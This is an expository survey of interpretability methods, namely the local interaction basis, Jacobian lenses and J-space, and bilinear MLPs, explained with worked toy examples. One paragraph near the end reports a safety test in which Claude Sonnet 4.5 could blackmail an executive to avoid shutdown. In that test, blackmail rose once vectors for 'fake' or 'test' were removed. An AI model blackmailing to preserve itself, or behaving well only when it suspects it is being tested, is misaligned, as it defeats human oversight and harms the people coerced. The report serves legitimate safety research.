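PCA and semi-NMF choose directions from one layer's activations, without accounting for how later layers use them. But activations can vary a lot along a direction without affecting later layers. For example, the residual stream may still carry a high-variance vector that an earlier layer used but no later layer does, and PCA will keep it.

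The local interaction basis (LIB) uses Jacobians, the derivatives of one layer with respect to the layer before, to find and drop directions that have little effect on the next layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed and tested it in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). It worked on small networks but failed on language models, for reasons that also apply to other methods.

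### Weights that make no difference

LIB comes from a theory about why trained weights are hard to read. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, which Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call degeneracy in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, $W_O$ and $W_V$ can both change while their product stays the same. The paper argues that these free choices hide the network's structure, and that a description without them should be easier to interpret.

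To count the free choices they adapt singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning due to Sumio Watanabe. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of all weight settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$. The learning coefficient is

$$\lambda = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon)$$

in the limit of small $\varepsilon$. With three weights and a loss of $w_1^2$, the volume grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Doubling it gives 1, the number of weights that matter. Free directions can also interfere with each other. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, one can change either weight alone from zero, but not both, and $2\lambda$ is again 1.

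Bushnaq and colleagues change two things to make this useful for interpretability. They measure the loss as the difference from the original network's outputs, so that two different functions with equal training loss don't count as the same. They also keep $\varepsilon$ above zero, so that weights with a negligible effect count as free.

Suppose a layer multiplies its activations $a$ by $W$ to get $p=Wa$. The derivative of the network's $k$-th output with respect to one weight is

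$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\,a_j.$$

One factor depends on the activations and the other on a Jacobian, and either can leave weights free:

- If some combination of the activations is zero on every input, one can add any multiple of that combination to any row of $W$ without changing $Wa$.
- If the output does not respond to some combination of the entries of $p$, the weights that write to that combination have no effect, at least for small changes.

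The nonlinearity also leaves freedom in the weights. If two ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same inputs, one can mix their input weights and undo the mixture in their output weights. LIB deals with the freedom in the activations and Jacobians, but not with the freedom from these matched neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues prove that, in some coordinates, each free choice that comes from dependent activations or matched neurons removes at least one interaction between adjacent layers. LIB uses different coordinates, so its interactions could still be dense.

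### The algorithm

LIB starts at the last chosen layer and works backwards, because each layer's directions depend on those already chosen for the next. Write $a^l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on input $x$, and $\mu^l$ for their mean over $n$ inputs. The last layer gets ordinary PCA without rescaling, $\hat a^L=U^L(a^L-\mu^L)$. Every earlier layer then goes through these steps:

1. Centre the activations and find their principal components, the rows of $U$ in

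$$G=\frac1n\sum_x (a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top=U^\top D\,U.$$

2. Drop directions whose variance is almost zero, and whiten the others by dividing each by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde a=(D^{1/2})^+\,U\,(a-\mu).$$

The plus sign means that zeros in $D$ stay zero while other entries are inverted.

3. Compute the Jacobian to the next layer's LIB features on every input, $J_{ij}(x)=\partial \hat a^{\,l+1}_i/\partial \tilde a^{\,l}_j$. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix with a column for each direction in the current layer.

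4. Take the SVD of that matrix. Its right singular vectors are the rows of $V$ in

$$M=\frac1n\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)=V^\top\Lambda V.$$

5. Rotate to these vectors, drop those with singular values near zero, and multiply the others by their singular values:

$$\hat a=\Lambda^{1/2}V\,\tilde a.$$

Whitening gives every direction variance 1 and removes correlations between directions. Any later rotation preserves both properties, so the Jacobians alone can determine the axes in the last rotation. The final rescaling makes a feature larger if the next layer responds to it more.

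To adapt the method to transformers, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite the model as a chain of layers that also pass the residual stream along, so every cut through the chain includes everything that later layers can use. They fold biases into the weights with a constant coordinate, as Ahmad and colleagues later did. They also make the variance inside layer normalization a separate feature, because otherwise every input direction would affect every output direction.

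The Jacobian also has a block for every pair of token positions, and calculating them all would take a lot of compute. Instead, they add up the outputs at different positions with random signs and differentiate the sum, which gives the right $M$ on average. For GPT-2 small, they used 51 million tokens for the PCA and 512,000 for the Jacobians, and the Jacobian step took about 24 GPU-hours.

LIB's predecessor, the global interaction basis, uses Jacobians to the final layer instead of the next one. Bushnaq and colleagues derive it from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, by assuming that activations and Jacobians are independent and that different layers can be treated separately. They call these strong assumptions. In practice the two bases gave similar results, and the researchers preferred the local version because it takes less computation.

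Both bases have an advantage over an SVD of the weights. Changing a layer's coordinates by any invertible matrix, and adjusting the next weights to match, leaves their features the same except for signs and any ties between singular values. After whitening, the activations in the old and new coordinates can differ only by a rotation, and $M$ rotates with them. Folding a normalization gain into the weights turned the top singular vector of the example matrix by more than 30 degrees, but it wouldn't change LIB's features.

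### A third direction that nothing reads

Now add a third coordinate to the running example, so that $f_1=(1,0,0)$ and $f_2=(0.6,0.8,0)$. On every input, the third coordinate is $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability, regardless of which feature is active. Its mean square is 10. The next layer ignores it:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&0.8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without centring, PCA and the Jacobian give the following.

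| PCA rank | Direction | Mean square | Share of total | Singular value of the Jacobian after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 10 | 91% | 0 |
| 2 | $(0.894,\ 0.447,\ 0)$ | 0.8 | 7% | 1.13 |
| 3 | $(0.447,\ -0.894,\ 0)$ | 0.2 | 2% | 0.28 |

The top principal component is the one direction that has no effect on the next layer. LIB drops it, as Bushnaq and colleagues intended, but the two remaining directions are the same mixtures that SVD found. LIB ranks $(0.894, 0.447, 0)$ first, and this feature equals 1.13 on every input, so it doesn't distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$. The other feature is 0.28 on $f_1$ inputs and $-0.28$ on $f_2$ inputs.

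As with semi-NMF, centring doesn't recover the features. After centring, LIB returns a single feature that is positive for $f_1$ and negative for $f_2$.

Whitening does remove one obstacle that SVD faces. The two features overlap in the original plane, but their whitened vectors are perpendicular, because they are never active together. What remains is a condition on the next layer's outputs. If the weights on the first two coordinates were

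$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

the outputs would be $(1,0)$ for $f_1$ and $(0,2)$ for $f_2$, and LIB would return one feature for each. An SVD of this matrix still mixes them. LIB fails with the original weights because the outputs $(1,0.6)$ and $(0.6,1)$ are not perpendicular. The features themselves don't have to be perpendicular, but their effects do.

### One-to-one interactions in a linear network

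In a network without nonlinearities, each LIB feature interacts with exactly one feature in the next layer. If we again leave out centring, we can write the last step as $a^L=Wa^{L-1}$. In terms of the whitened activations, this is $a^L=W'\tilde a$, where $W'=WU^\top D^{1/2}$ has the SVD $P\Sigma Q^\top$.

Whitened activations have the identity as their covariance, so the last layer's is

$$W'W'^\top=P\Sigma^2P^\top.$$

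The principal components of the last layer are therefore the columns of $P$, and its LIB features are

$$\hat a^L=P^\top W'\tilde a=\Sigma Q^\top\tilde a.$$

The Jacobian is $\Sigma Q^\top$ on every input, so $M=Q\Sigma^2Q^\top$. That gives $V=Q^\top$ and $\Lambda^{1/2}=\Sigma$, and the features one layer earlier are

$$\hat a^{L-1}=\Sigma Q^\top\tilde a=\hat a^L.$$

Each feature passes unchanged to the next layer and affects no other. The same argument applies to every earlier layer.

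This also shows that LIB adds little in the linear case, where its features are the principal components of the final output, traced back through the network. Running PCA after applying the weights, rather than before, would give the same features, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge for layers just before a linear map.

The proof no longer holds with nonlinearities, because the Jacobian varies between inputs. The SVD of the Jacobian on one input gives the sparsest interactions for that input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the SVD of the stacked Jacobians as a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset, and haven't proved that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

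The guess can go wrong in the running example if we add a bias of $-0.7$ to each of the two outputs of $W$ and then apply a ReLU. An $f_1$ input now gives $(0.3,0)$ and an $f_2$ input gives $(0,0.3)$, so the layer separates the features perfectly. On each input, the only nonzero row of the Jacobian is the active feature. But LIB averages over inputs, and the average of $f_1f_1^\top$ and $f_2f_2^\top$ has mixtures of the two features as its eigenvectors, so LIB returns $(0.894,0.447,0)$ again.

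### Measuring the edges

Bushnaq and colleagues draw the network as a graph in which the nodes are LIB features and each edge shows how strongly a feature affects one in the next layer. They measure this with integrated gradients, a method that came from economics and that researchers later used to explain a network's output by its inputs. If $F$ maps one layer's features to the next layer's, the amount of feature $i$ due to feature $j$ on input $x$ is

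$$A_{ij}(x)=\hat a^{\,l}_j(x)\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=\alpha\hat a^{\,l}(x)}d\alpha.$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations. An edge is the root mean square of $A_{ij}(x)$ over all inputs, because positive and negative values could cancel in a plain average.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the choice of method, justifies it with five requirements. The first four are that:

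- networks that compute the same function get the same attributions;
- the attributions add up to the value they explain;
- a feature with no influence gets zero;
- the attributions of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the attributions.

These requirements allow integration along any path on which no activation reverses direction, or an average over such paths. Only the straight-line path also satisfies the fifth requirement, which is that if one rotates the coordinates so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis receives all the attribution.

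Whether integrated gradients are the unique attribution method depends on which requirements one accepts. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves uniqueness under four different sets of requirements, but a reader of Apollo Research's post rejected the requirement that attributions add up. Taking the root mean square breaks this requirement anyway. The practical argument for integrated gradients is stronger, because testing every pair of $d$ features by ablation takes about $d^2$ runs of the layer, while integrated gradients need a number of gradient computations proportional to $d$.

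The method also needs a baseline, the point where the line starts, and Apollo Research acknowledges having no principled way to choose it. The choice can greatly change the attributions. Suppose a feature with value $z$ produces $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If $z=2$, integrating from 0 to 2 with the bias fixed correctly gives an attribution of 1, since removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. But if the bias is treated as a coordinate $c$ that goes from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 2, the function is $c-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-z)$. The ReLU is then off along the whole line, so the feature gets an attribution of 0 and the constant gets 1.

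Bushnaq and colleagues test sparsity by sorting the edges by size and removing as many of the smallest as they can while the network still performs well. To remove an edge, they compute one target feature as if the source feature were zero, but use the source feature's actual value for all other targets. If they underestimate the size of an important edge, they remove it too early and overestimate how many edges the network needs.

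They also look for modules, groups of features that interact mostly with each other, by applying a standard clustering algorithm to the logarithms of the edge sizes. The logarithm comes from the theory of degeneracy. Connections below about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ hardly affect the loss at scale $\varepsilon$, and, by a rough argument, the effects of stronger ones add up in proportion to their logarithms.

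In the running example, the two edges are 1.13 and 0.28. As with the singular values, the larger one belongs to the mixture that is the same on every input.

### The premises

LIB relies on three premises about the network:

1. A layer has no more features than dimensions, so a single basis has room for all of them.
2. One basis suits every input, although the Jacobian changes from input to input.
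3. Features interact sparsely, and the SVD of the stacked Jacobians finds the basis in which they do.

Bushnaq and colleagues adopted the first premise deliberately, although it conflicts with superposition, for which evidence was already growing. They wanted to test the simplest version of the theory first, and to try an approach that didn't depend on the same assumption as other researchers' work.

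### Modular addition

The first test used a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 and has a 128-dimensional residual stream. Researchers already knew roughly how such models work. The models represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine these into terms like $\cos(\omega(x+y))$. A good feature before the attention layer should therefore contain a single frequency, which can be checked without a person reading examples.

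Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and compared LIB with PCA.

- **Irrelevant directions:** Among the first 25 features between attention and the MLP, PCA had around 14 over the five models that seemed to affect nothing later. LIB had three. In the last layer PCA kept many more, but that is the case that running PCA after the weights would fix.
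- **Single frequencies:** They counted the features with over 90% of their variance in one frequency term, among the top ten of each layer. LIB had 74 over the five models and PCA had 68. The whole gap comes from one model, where the counts were 13 and 5. On the other four, PCA was slightly ahead, 63 to 61.
- **Sparse interactions:** LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. The threshold was 99.9% accuracy.
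- **Modules:** In one model the clusters mostly matched the frequencies that the model used. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they picked this model because it was the simplest, and they also tuned a clustering parameter for it. The other graphs were less clear.

LIB therefore removed unused directions, as the Jacobian step is meant to do, but the evidence that its remaining directions are better is weak. Replacing LIB with the global interaction basis made almost no difference. In the model used for this comparison, the global basis needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, while LIB needed 133 and 82.

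### Animals and vehicles

LIB did best on small image classifiers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons. The networks were not very accurate, reaching 46.6–48.4% compared with 41% for logistic regression on the pixels. In every layer and for every seed, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the model they show, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough.

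LIB also found one direction in each layer that accounts for almost all of the network's separation of animals from vehicles. The AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random animal above a random vehicle, was 0.946 for the full network and 0.932 for the single LIB direction in the final layer. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance in this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its value on each image with the average value for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

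Because the intervention gives the network the right category, it would probably have raised accuracy for any direction that the later layers use in this way. The size of the gain is more informative. The network put 88.2% of images in the right category, and an image in the wrong category can hardly get the right class, so accuracy on images in the right category was about 47.6/88.2, or 54%. If the intervention had corrected every category and harmed nothing else, overall accuracy would probably have been about 54% too. The other 46% of the variance therefore seems to have been mostly noise. This is the best evidence that any LIB direction is a feature, because it combines a prediction about the direction with a change in the network's behaviour.

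### Language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT-2 small and to TinyStories-1M, a model with one million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In GPT-2 small, the first four LIB directions were easy to interpret. About 97% of their variance depended on the token's position in the text:

- The first direction separates the first token from all others.
- The second grows with the position.
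- The third and fourth follow a wave.

PCA found very similar directions, so the Jacobian step had added nothing here.

The other directions were hard to interpret. Feature 105, in the middle of the model, responded most strongly to the first tokens of surnames and brand names, but it also responded to other text. Feature 109's strongest positive examples were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and its strongest negative examples were mostly the token "cos". Neither label predicted the examples with intermediate values. Of three more features chosen at random, two had no clear meaning, and the third seemed to involve watching, but only at its negative extreme. PCA directions were about as hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues also judged, subjectively, that SAE features were easier to interpret than LIB features.

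LIB did not make the interactions much sparser. In GPT-2 small, 80–95% of the edges could be removed with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which the paper acknowledges is a large increase. LIB needed slightly fewer edges in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. The graph showed that position features influence most outputs of the attention layer, which researchers already knew. Otherwise, the edges across attention and the MLP were dense, and the clustering found no modules.

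LIB had a clearer sparsity advantage on TinyStories-1M, with fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. This might be because the model is smaller or because the Jacobian step used 10 million tokens, about 20 times as many as for GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because they reasoned that even improving from 80% of edges removed to 90% would leave the graph too dense to interpret. That seems right for their purpose, but it leaves the exact size of LIB's advantage on GPT-2 small uncertain.

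### Why it probably failed

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB in its current form is not applicable to large language models, and they speculate that the first premise was wrong, because language models have more features than dimensions. Apollo Research's summary post, *The Local Interaction Basis*, calls the work "mostly a negative result".

The results fit that explanation. The addition task needs a few frequencies in 128 dimensions, and the image classifier has ten classes, so a basis has plenty of directions for both. GPT-2 small has to represent names, grammar, topics and much else in 768 dimensions. If it stores several thousand features, the directions of any basis will be mixtures of features, whichever rotation is chosen.

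*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which is compatible with dense LIB interactions. The finding suggests that an ordinary basis may be enough inside the MLP, but LIB treats the whole MLP as one step between two cuts through the model, so neurons never become nodes of its graph. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and each writes its own direction into the 768-dimensional stream, giving four times as many directions as a basis of the stream can contain.

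A reader of Apollo Research's post suggested saturated softmaxes as another explanation, since a softmax passes on almost no gradient when it puts nearly all its weight on one entry. Someone doubted this in a reply, because averaging gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results. The second premise is harder to rule out as a cause. The ReLU example has no more features than dimensions, and LIB still returns mixtures because it averages Jacobians over inputs that use different features. The experiments didn't vary the two premises separately, so they can't show how much each contributed.

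Bushnaq and colleagues proposed extending LIB to use more directions than dimensions, but later turned to decomposing the parameters instead. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects to any method that decomposes each layer's activations in isolation, because the result is likely to describe the statistics of the activations rather than what the model computes with. LIB partly avoids this problem because its Jacobians take the next layer into account, but it still assumes that the model's features are directions that together span the activations. Bushnaq later argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model's features need not form a basis or a dictionary for its activations. If he is right, allowing more directions would not have been enough to fix LIB.

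## Jacobians as linear maps from activations to outputs

LIB follows a direction's effect one layer at a time and uses Jacobians only to choose axes. Other methods differentiate the model's final output and study the Jacobian itself. This Jacobian differs between inputs, so a researcher can compute it for one prompt or average it over many.

### One prompt or an average

In the running example with the bias of $-0.7$ and the ReLU after $W$, we treat the two outputs as the scores of the tokens "fire" (for $f_1$) and "ice" (for $f_2$). Multiplying each input by each of two Jacobians gives the following.

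| | Scores on a fire input | Scores on an ice input |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3) |
| Jacobian from the fire input | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Average of both Jacobians | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.5) |

The Jacobian from the fire input ranks the wrong token first on an ice input, because its row for "ice" is zero. The average Jacobian, $W/2$, ranks the right token first on both inputs but brings back the leak that the ReLU removes. Neither matrix gives the model's actual scores, because differentiation drops the constant 0.7.

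Averaging Jacobians over contexts can also hide a direction completely. If a direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, its average derivative is zero, the same as for a direction the model never uses. A direction for "good" might behave this way if its effect depends on whether "not" appears earlier.

### An exact matrix for one prompt

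Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, built a matrix that reproduces the output itself instead of small changes to it. If $x_0,\dots,x_k$ are the starting vectors of a prompt's tokens and $y$ is the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into next-token scores, then

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{k}J_i^{+}x_i,$$

with one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each token.

The method works on models in which every operation has the form $A(x)\,x$, an input-dependent matrix times the input. Golden runs the model on the prompt and holds each $A(x)$ at the value it takes there:

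- In normalization, he freezes the number that divides the vector.
- In the MLP, he freezes the nonlinear factor of the activation function. Swish, for example, is $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, and he freezes the sigmoid.
- In attention, he freezes the attention weights that come out of the softmax.

Only matrix multiplications and additions remain, so the output is now a linear function of the starting vectors. The linear layers must have no bias terms, since a constant like the 0.7 above would make the equation false. Golden has the differentiation software treat the frozen terms as constants. This changes the model's Jacobian but not its output, and he calls the new one the detached Jacobian.

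Freezing the sigmoid in a Swish unit lets the slope times the input reproduce the output. With $\beta=1$ and an input of 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. With the sigmoid frozen, the slope is also 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives exactly 1.762. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, which gives 2.18. The ordinary Jacobian's error is larger for normalization. Scaling a vector up or down leaves its normalized version unchanged, so the Jacobian multiplied by the vector gives zero.

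Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In double precision the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, about the size of rounding error, while the ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. An eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B.

He then took the SVD of each token's matrix. The input singular vectors can be compared with the starting vectors of tokens, and the output singular vectors can be read with vocabulary projection. Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". For this prompt, the output vectors gave "most" and "first", and the input vectors gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt.

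The matrices also have very few important directions. Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single term of its SVD typically accounts for well over 90% of its squared Frobenius norm. Golden interprets this top term as a scaffold of common, grammatical continuations and counts 21 of the 100 phrases as examples.

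His comparison of the two models is less convincing. He writes that Qwen's secondary vectors contain non-English tokens in "nearly every example", but he counts only 38 phrases out of 100. He describes Llama's vectors as more abstract than Qwen's based on 14 phrases. Both claims are one reader's impressions of word lists, and they have the same weaknesses as interpretations of weight matrices based on such lists.

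### Does a map for one prompt describe a mechanism?

The exact reconstruction confirms the algebra behind Golden's matrices but not their interpretation. For any nonzero vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ also sends $x$ to $y$ exactly, whatever the model did in between. Golden's matrices are more worth studying than this one because they come from the model's own weights.

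The frozen terms also contain many of the decisions worth explaining. In the circuit for "John gave a drink to", the inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend. Golden's map takes the final attention weights as given, so it can show that the output contains a copy of "Mary" but not why the model copied "Mary" instead of "John".

A mechanism should also predict how the output changes when the input changes. The Swish unit responds to a small increase in its input with a slope of 1.091, but the frozen map gives 0.881. Golden accepts that his matrices hold only at the exact input and would be very different a short distance away, though the title of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), suggests a stronger claim. He argues that real inputs are tokens, so behaviour between them doesn't matter. That is fair for small changes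 to a vector, but an ordinary change such as replacing "Marin" with another place name also requires a new set of matrices.

Golden used the matrices for steering, as evidence that they capture meaning. He computed the matrix up to an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the tokens of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote about hiking "the Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. He gives three such examples, one per model, and does not compare the method with ordinary steering. A matrix close to rank one maps every input to roughly a multiple of the same output vector, so the method may amount to adding a fixed steering vector.

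A single map is best treated as an exact record of which paths produced the output on one prompt. Golden plans to compute many maps and look for regularities. This could provide evidence about mechanisms, since a pattern that recurs across prompts would help predict what happens on new ones.

### Directions that depend on a chosen output

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). Unlike PCA, PRCA combines activations and gradients over many inputs to find the directions that contribute most to one chosen output.

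Let $a$ be a layer's activation vector and $c$ the gradient of the chosen output with respect to it. The product $a\cdot c$ estimates how much the activations contribute to that output. (Other attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, give other choices of $c$.) PRCA looks for perpendicular unit directions, the columns of $U$, that keep as much of this contribution as possible:

$$\max_{U^\top U=I}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)\cdot(U^\top c)\big].$$

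The solution is the set of eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[ac^\top+ca^\top]$ with the largest eigenvalues. Replacing $c$ by $a$ turns this into PCA without centring.

If the output in the running example is the score of "fire", its gradient is $f_1$ on fire inputs and zero on ice inputs, so the matrix is $f_1f_1^\top$ and PRCA returns $f_1$ exactly. If the output is the score of "ice", PRCA returns $f_2$. If the output is the sum of the two scores, the matrix is $f_1f_1^\top+f_2f_2^\top$, and its top eigenvector is $(0.894, 0.447)$, the same mixture that SVD and LIB returned.

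The improvement comes from analyzing one output at a time. PRCA only requires directions to be perpendicular within a single output's analysis, so it still blends overlapping features that affect the same output. A layer also no longer has a single decomposition. Someone has to choose the output, which makes the method somewhat more like a supervised probe, and the results leave out features that don't affect that output.

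### The Jacobian lens

A language model comes with a natural list of outputs, its vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token its own direction at every layer. Barez and colleagues set it out as follows. Let $h_\ell^t$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A change to this vector can affect the final layer at the same position and at every later one, so the lens averages over all of these effects:

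$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right],\qquad p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The first formula gives one square matrix per layer. The second replaces the remaining layers with that matrix, applies the model's usual normalization and unembedding, and produces a ranked list of tokens.

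Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens, which applies vocabulary projection to activations. The J-lens also accounts for what later layers do to a vector and how it affects later tokens, so a high-ranking token is one that the activation tends to make the model output at some point.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens and computed it from 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. They found that the two lenses agree in the last several layers and that the J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers. They also compared it with the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer, while the J-lens could show intermediate steps. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens's top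 token for Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 at first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers.

The rows of $W_UJ_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. In the running example they point exactly along $f_1$ and $f_2$, although the singular vectors of the average Jacobian are mixtures of the two. The lens recovers the features because each one has its own token and the token directions don't have to be perpendicular.

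The example favors the method, though, because the later layers detect each feature with the feature's own direction. If they used the rows $(1,-0.75)$ and $(0,2.5)$ instead, each J-lens vector would respond to one feature and ignore the other, but it would lie 37 degrees away from the direction of the feature it detects. A J-lens vector is the direction to which the output is most sensitive on average, and the model may write the concept along a different direction.

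### J-space and its causal tests

A vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so one can write any activation as a mixture of J-lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the two assumptions that made semi-NMF work on the running example, non-negative amounts and sparsity. They define J-space as the set of all points that a non-negative combination of at most $k$ J-lens vectors can reach, usually with $k$ no larger than 25. A greedy search finds a good combination for a given activation. J-space therefore depends entirely on the lens. (Barez and colleagues use the name for the range of layers in which the lens works best, roughly 38–92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

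The combinations never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. To find out whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues mostly used swaps. They put the J-lens vectors of two concepts into the columns of a matrix $V$, computed the amounts $c=V^{\dagger}h$ with the pseudoinverse, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation alone. In the running example, this turns $f_1$ exactly into $f_2$, which using dot products instead of the pseudoinverse wouldn't do because of the 0.6 overlap.

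For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the model than direct swaps of the answers, which is evidence against the "ant" vector simply containing some "6".

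In the most informative experiments, Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. They obtained the direction by averaging activations, without using the lens. They then swapped each part in two tasks. In the first, the model had to name an item it had thought of, such as a sport. The second used 90 two-step questions.

| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New answer to a two-step question |
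|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only about 6–7% of the direction's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the two-step task.

The naming results partly follow from how the lens works. A J-lens vector is an average gradient of a token's score, so it should be more effective at making the model output that token than most changes of the same size. The two-step results are better evidence, because the model has to use the swapped concept to arrive at a different word.

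Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same swap correctly changes the answers to different questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the lens vector was only weakly active before the swap, so the model may represent those concepts along other directions.

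Only some of the model's behavior depends on these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model worked on a Spanish passage, its answers to questions about the language changed. For example, when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

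They also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of removal in a safety test, a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. When they removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

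These interventions make J-lens vectors better supported as features than most directions from factorizations, but the method finds only directions that correspond to single tokens in the vocabulary. A concept that takes several tokens, such as "prompt injection", appears as separate words, and a property with no name may not appear at all. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers lack such features or the average Jacobian is too crude to detect them.

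J-lens vectors are probably approximations of the directions the model uses, even where the lens works. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP amplifies different directions. In the middle layers, it amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. At the start of that range, however, it amplified the SAE directions closest to J-space even more, which they take as a sign that these may be nearer to the directions the model uses.

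## Weight decompositions that drop the assumptions of SVD

Two lines of research drop the assumptions that make SVD a poor fit for MLPs and for overlapping features. The first replaces the MLP's nonlinearity with a product, so that the weights describe the layer exactly. The second leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for weight components that may overlap.

### Bilinear MLPs

A bilinear MLP has no activation function. It computes two linear maps of its input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

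$$g(x)=(W_1x)\odot(W_2x).$$

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP, like those of Llama and Gemma, but without the nonlinearity. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) analysed it in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Pick any output direction $u$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_1$ and $W_2$. Then

$$u\cdot g(x)=\sum_i u_i\,(a_i\cdot x)(b_i\cdot x)=x^\top Q\,x,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_i u_i\,(a_ib_i^\top+b_ia_i^\top).$$

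$Q$ is the interaction matrix for $u$. It is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and

$$u\cdot g(x)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k\cdot x)^2.$$

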